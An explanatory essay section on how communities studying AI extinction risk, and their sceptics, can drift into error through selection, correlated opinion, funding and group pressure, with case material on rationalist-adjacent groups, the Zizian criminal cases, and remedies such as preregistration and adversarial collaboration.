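Only governments can easily impose such a rule, and they would have to justify it to the public. The public might more readily support a pause that begins only if independent tests find a specific danger than one that begins immediately based on a forecast. But governments would need to set up the tests, and decide who can order a pause, before anyone knows which company it would hurt.

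## How communities that study speculative risks go wrong

Weather forecasters learn within hours whether they were right, but people who study human extinction may work for a whole career without finding out. The same is true of people who think the danger is nonsense, so if either group drifts into error, its members will rarely see events that show them the mistake.

A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose social pressure within a group pushes its average estimate of a risk up by one percentage point a year, and each year experience removes a share *c* of the error that has built up. The error stops growing when the correction equals the push, which happens when the error reaches

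1/*c* percentage points.

If experience removes half the error each year, the estimate ends up only 2 points too high, but if it removes 2%, the error grows towards 50 points. A group that rewards people for being calm could push the estimate down instead.

### People who already believe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief. They also point out that many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously.

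Suppose 10,000 people hear about a risk and 1,000 of them are alarmed. If 20% of the alarmed people and 1% of the others go to work on it, the new field has 200 alarmed members and 90 calm ones. About 69% of the field is alarmed before anyone in it has done any research, compared with 10% of those who heard about the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect this effect but don't measure it. Measuring it would require asking people for their estimates before they joined the community and again some years later. Every field selects its members to some extent. People who take up cancer research, for example, usually already think cancer is a serious problem. And some people join because they examined the argument carefully and found it convincing.

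One check is to ask experts who chose their field for reasons other than the risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. So the worry extends beyond people who study AI risk, though the figure may be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

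### Counting one opinion many times

Suppose a careful reader is three times as likely to accept an argument if it is sound as if it is flawed. If ten such readers accept it independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If one reader checks the argument and the other nine trust that person, the ratio is only 3. Most groups are somewhere in between, and their members may not know how independent their judgments are.

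There is good experimental evidence that people influence one another in this way. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's guesses. Those students' guesses became more alike but no more accurate, and the students became more confident in them.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, Asterisk, 2025) describes a cruder method, used by the leader of a small group in the rationalist community, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more clearly. When a member objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several other followers for their views. Even if three of them agreed with the objection, he could send the fourth, who disagreed, to talk to the objector.

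If each of four followers has a 25% chance of siding with the leader, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68.

So about two-thirds of objectors would hear from someone who took the leader's side, although only a quarter of his followers did.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, four months of paid discussion changed few minds. This is evidence that discussion doesn't always make people agree, and it fits better with people arriving with fixed views than with views spreading between them.

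But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that estimates in later tournaments could converge without anyone having learned anything about AI. Organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they sometimes reward people for predicting one another's forecasts. People who know the published medians from 2022 could use them as a starting point, which would narrow the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor give no example of this happening.

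### A high estimate as a sign of loyalty

Narayanan and Kapoor charge that in the AI safety community, a high "p(doom)" (an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe) seems to have become a way to show identity and commitment. They offer no data for this claim.

Someone who puts a risk at 90% may lose the respect of outsiders, and accepting that loss is a good way to show loyalty to the group. But someone who honestly believed the figure would risk the same loss, so we can't tell from a high estimate alone whether it reflects loyalty or belief. An experimenter could ask half the members of a group for an estimate under their own names and the other half for an anonymous one. If loyalty inflates the estimates, the named ones should be higher.

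The same test would work on sceptics, with the prediction reversed. In some company 0.01% is the loyal answer.

### Critics who stay away

A field can lose potential critics because they choose to ignore it. *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*, a question on LessWrong, quotes a comment about why many engineers who build AI ignore the arguments for doom. The commenter says that, from a distance, these engineers see a field that has disagreed about basic matters for years, has produced few predictions that set its theories apart, and will carry on however well anyone criticises one part of it. The commenter treats these as signs that something is wrong with the field. This is one person's explanation and isn't based on a survey of the engineers.

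More detailed testimony comes from two insiders. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the field while working at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. They argued that what they called the "techno-utopian approach" dominated it. This approach combines three beliefs:

- It would be valuable for people to become "posthuman", with much longer and happier lives.
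- The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so a larger number of happy people is better.
- The effects of present choices on the distant future can matter more than their effects on people alive today.

The combination leads to an odd definition of existential risk. If any permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology is an existential catastrophe, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life with little technical progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this.

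Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that the three beliefs are unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp say that an unusual view may still be correct, but they argue that a field that studies dangers to everyone should not rely on one set of values.

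This is a stronger criticism of the field's priorities than of its factual claims. Whether an AI could kill everyone does not depend on anyone's view of posthuman life, and people who care only about those alive today would still want to stop one from doing so. But values can affect which dangers people study and what they would sacrifice to prevent them.

When the paper came out, Cremer said that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. She said more than 20 people had reviewed it. Some gave careful feedback that improved it, but others, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. She said she didn't know whether that fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry and offered to fund critical work. Cremer later proposed reforms and was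 disappointed by how little came of them.

This is first-hand evidence that some people in the field feared the consequences of criticism. It doesn't show that funders punished anyone, and a 2024 academic collection, *An Anthology of Global Risk*, reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper.

In later arguments, defenders of effective altruism asked for other examples of critics who had suffered. Their opponents replied that there would be few examples because frightened critics don't publish. That may be true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone were frightened. An anonymous survey asking researchers what they had decided not to write would be more useful.

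### Where the money comes from

Cremer and Kemp also listed the field's funders. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. The foundation had given over $14 million to the Oxford institute where Cremer worked. Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, who all made fortunes in technology, had supported other organisations.

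These figures show that a few donors paid for much of the work. We can't tell from them whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, because donors who fear a danger naturally give to people who already fear it. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament produced the superforecasters' low median of 0.38%.

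The evidence from medicine is better. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices had favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Unlike those companies, a foundation has no products to sell, but the researchers it funds still need their next grant, and concluding that the danger is small weakens the case for giving them one.

### High-control groups

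Brennan describes perhaps half a dozen small groups around the rationalist community that adopted very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm. Others left members traumatised, and one, the Zizians, has been linked to several deaths.

Brennan interviewed ten people connected with the groups, and most of them blamed the beliefs as well as the pressure. Researchers at Leverage Research, an independent organisation, developed a theory meant to explain the whole mind and held long sessions in which they tried to repair their own minds. Some used "demons" as a metaphor for thoughts that spread between people, and later came to believe that the occult had real power. Factions eventually used rituals to fight one another.

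The researchers lived, worked and dated together, and the organisation arranged their meals and handled their post. Each research team kept its work secret from the others, so the sensible teams couldn't correct the strange ones. Outsiders unintentionally made the isolation worse, because members had to defend their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them.

Belief in an approaching AI catastrophe added to the pressure. Someone who thinks humanity is about to die out, and who can't get a job preventing it, may join any project that offers a chance to help. Ordinary quarrels can then seem very important. One interviewee remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether someone who ate the last chip would let down their comrades later.

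Brennan found that groups did better when they had a task in the outside world. A Leverage team that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal. Members of Benton House, a shared house for young rationalists, learned to drive and to program. This fits the model above, because someone who writes a program that doesn't run finds out the same day. But causation could also run the other way, since a group that is already falling apart will spend more time talking about itself.

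Ten interviews can't show how common such groups are. Brennan is a rationalist who knew several of the interviewees personally, which made them more open but is also a reason for caution. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Testing that would require a similar count of dysfunctional groups among churches, theatre companies and start-ups.

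### The Zizians

Outsiders call the group the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its leader. LaSota's lawyers say their client rejects the name and denies that the friends formed a cult, according to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News. The report says members appear to share radical beliefs about animal rights, veganism, gender identity and AI.

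SFist's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (2026) describes the six deaths. In November 2022, tenants facing eviction in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword. Lind lost an eye and shot one of the tenants dead. On 31 December, someone killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death, and within days a US border agent, David Maland, and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont.

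In February 2026, seven Zizians were in jail in three states awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Later that month, Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported that one member had left jail in Maryland on bail. In September, Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) covered the first hearing in the Vermont case in more than a year.

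| Defendant | Accusation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder, over the Vermont shootout | Pleaded not guilty; hearing on 28 September 2026; could face the death penalty (Keays) |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; denies killing them (WTOP News) |
| Michelle Zajko | Providing the gun that killed Maland | Still faced the charge in June 2026 (WTOP News) |
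| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs in Maryland | Still faced the charges in June 2026 (WTOP News) |
| LaSota | Possessing a gun as a fugitive, a federal charge | A judge had agreed to a competency evaluation by June 2026 (WTOP News) |
| LaSota | Obstructing the Pennsylvania murder inquiry, and disorderly conduct | Disappeared after getting bail in 2023; police arrested LaSota in Maryland in 2025 (SFist) |
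| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 (WHYY) |
| Suri Dao and Somni Leatham | The 2022 attack on Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 (WHYY) |

The defendants dispute important facts. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. Youngblut's lawyers wrote that there were reasons to doubt law enforcement's accounts, according to *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, July 2026).

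Brennan is confident that the violence came from an obscure theory of decision-making, which members took to mean that they should always escalate when someone threatened them. The theory resembles the ideas about threats behind Roko's basilisk. The explanation is plausible, because members had argued for the theory for years. But Brennan admits that any account of life inside the group is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. No jury had considered the evidence when the article appeared, either.

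The group is tiny, with nine people counting the seven defendants and the two members who died. By comparison, about 1,500 people answered LessWrong's 2014 reader survey, and the projection mentioned earlier put the number of alignment researchers alone at 500 by 2025.

Even so, four alleged murders could be a lot for a small community. If it had 5,000 members (a guess) and they killed people at the average American rate of about 6 per 100,000 a year, we would expect about three killings in ten years. Educated people with good jobs commit fewer murders than average, so we should probably expect fewer than that. But all four cases involve the same handful of people, so they are weak evidence about anyone else.

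None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. The Zizians also cared about animals, and their alleged crimes are no evidence about whether pigs suffer on factory farms. A violent offshoot is about as likely to form around a true belief as around a false one. A group's conduct matters more to someone who believes a claim only because the group's members vouch for it, because that person has lost a reason to trust them and should look at the argument itself.

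### After a prophecy fails

People who accuse a group of ignoring evidence often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book is a study of the followers of Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. A flying saucer was supposed to rescue the believers.

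The psychologists sent observers who pretended to be believers. In their account, when neither the flood nor the saucer came, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to recruit another believer than to admit the mistake.

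Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using recently opened archives. He argues that the group had tried to win converts well before the date, and that most members abandoned the belief soon after it. He also accuses the researchers of interfering. He says that observers invented psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the climax of the story.

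If Kelly is right, the best-known evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens belief is very weak. Some people do keep believing after a prophecy fails, although we can't tell how often from the following examples. After Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, many followers of the American preacher William Miller gave up, but others reinterpreted the date, and some of them founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Martin herself continued to report messages from space for decades.

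Psychologists also gave the book little scrutiny. Its story about other people's irrationality was satisfying, the archives with the evidence to correct it were closed, and textbooks repeated it for almost 70 years.

It is a poor guide to AI risk in any case. The best-known people who warn of catastrophe have mostly avoided naming a date, so nobody can watch how they react when it passes. A better test is how they respond when smaller predictions fail. The AI Futures Project, for example, graded its own forecasts.

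### Communities of sceptics

The same pressures can act on people who dismiss a risk. A newsletter that debunks hype will attract readers who enjoy the debunking, and its writers may find it awkward to report that some of the hype was correct. In early 2020 many people who thought only hypochondriacs worried about the new coronavirus could point to others who agreed with them. Brennan credits the rationalists with being right about the virus when many others were not.

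Another year without extinction, like another harmless AI release, is only weak evidence against a small risk, even though sceptics about extinction also seem to gain support each year.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and leave them out, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That rule is reasonable for deciding when a government may coerce someone, but it doesn't help in estimating the risk, because an estimate corrected only for the errors that push it up will come out too low.

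Sceptics have commercial interests too, and these can be larger. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. Not all of its donors think the risk is small, but they have a commercial interest in voters thinking so.

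Grba suspects the opposite interest, arguing that institutes close to the industry help it by spreading speculation about AI's enormous power. A company may gain when investors believe its product could transform the world, but lose when legislators believe the product could end the world. So a critic who points to a financial interest needs to show whether it favors exaggerating the risk or playing it down, and then check whether the claim is true anyway.

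Mockery also brings rewards. Grba writes of "infantile fantasies" and "intellectual charlatanism", which are more entertaining to read than a discussion of likelihood ratios. In 2021 Steve Rathje and colleagues studied 2.7 million social media posts by American politicians and news organisations, and found that each extra word about the opposing political side raised the odds of a post being shared by 67%. Arguments about AI may work differently, but people who mock "doomers" or "AI bros" online probably get a similar reward.

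A reader can ask the same questions about both communities. Did members hold the view before they studied the subject? How many of them checked the argument themselves? What happens to a member who moves to a middling estimate of the risk? Who funds the work, and would the funding stop if the conclusion changed?

### Registering predictions

Groups can create some of the feedback that the world doesn't give them, for example by writing down predictions before the results are known. The best evidence that this helps comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register in advance which result they would measure, 17 of 30 trials found a benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, such as the quality of the treatments that new ones had to beat, but registration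 made it harder to search the data for something that looked like success.

Registering predictions works less well when the outcome is a century away. Groups that study extinction can register only predictions about earlier events, and the results are evidence about the risk of extinction only if the argument for that risk implies those predictions.

### Working with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. This can work very well when they have data. Daniel Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalysed the data in 2023 and agreed that happiness levels off among the least happy people but keeps rising for most others.

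The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, discussed it for several weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

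| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100** | 20% | 0.12% |
| **Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years** | 40% | 30% |

The first row gives the final estimates, and neither group had moved substantially towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point. The second row covers a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the two sides were surprisingly close on these. They disagreed mostly about how soon the harms would come and how bad they would be.

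Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. For instance, some people expect the world to change slowly and to cope, if imperfectly, and a few weeks of reading about AI won't change that expectation.

The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it what most experts think. It is fairly good evidence that patient discussion doesn't bring the two sides together, even when people take it seriously. But it turned a vague dispute into a list of questions, some of which will be answered within four years.

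### Paying critics and publishing changes of mind

Organisations can also pay outsiders to criticise their work. In 2022 effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement and received over 300 entries. Prizes do attract criticism, but it is much less clear whether the criticism changes what an organisation does. Critics who hope for another prize may also avoid the objections that would upset the judges most. It would help if someone other than the organisation chose and paid the critics, and if the organisation had to publish a reply.

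Some people publish their changes of mind, as Joe Carlsmith did when he raised his estimate from about 5% to roughly 10%. There seems to be little evidence about how this affects a group, but it does allow a useful check. Today's estimate should already equal the average of the possible later ones, so changes of about the same size should go up about as often as down. Suppose a group's members publish 16 such changes and 15 are upwards. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 15 rises would be about 1 in 3,900. Either the group has had a remarkable run of bad news, or it has reacted too slowly to the news it had, or something other than evidence is pushing its estimates up.

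### Rules for groups

Brennan advises people who might join an intense group to keep their job, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends outside the group, and to choose work that can visibly fail. Before accepting something because everyone around them believes it, they should check it themselves or ask someone the group did not introduce to them. Most of this advice would suit any small organisation with a large mission.

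Communities can help by staying friendly with people who drift into such groups, so that they can have an ordinary conversation without defending their new friends. Communities can also be honest about how few jobs there are in AI safety, and stop treating people without one as if their lives were pointless. None of this has been tested in a trial, but it takes little effort and would do little harm if it didn't work.

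Brennan also suggests that people should trust a long, abstract chain of reasoning less when it concludes that it is acceptable to hurt someone, and that some acts, such as murder, should be off limits however good the argument for them seems. Such a rule might occasionally forbid something justified. But far more people have been wrongly convinced that they had to kill for a great cause than have been right about it, and someone convinced by such an argument will have trouble telling which group they are in.
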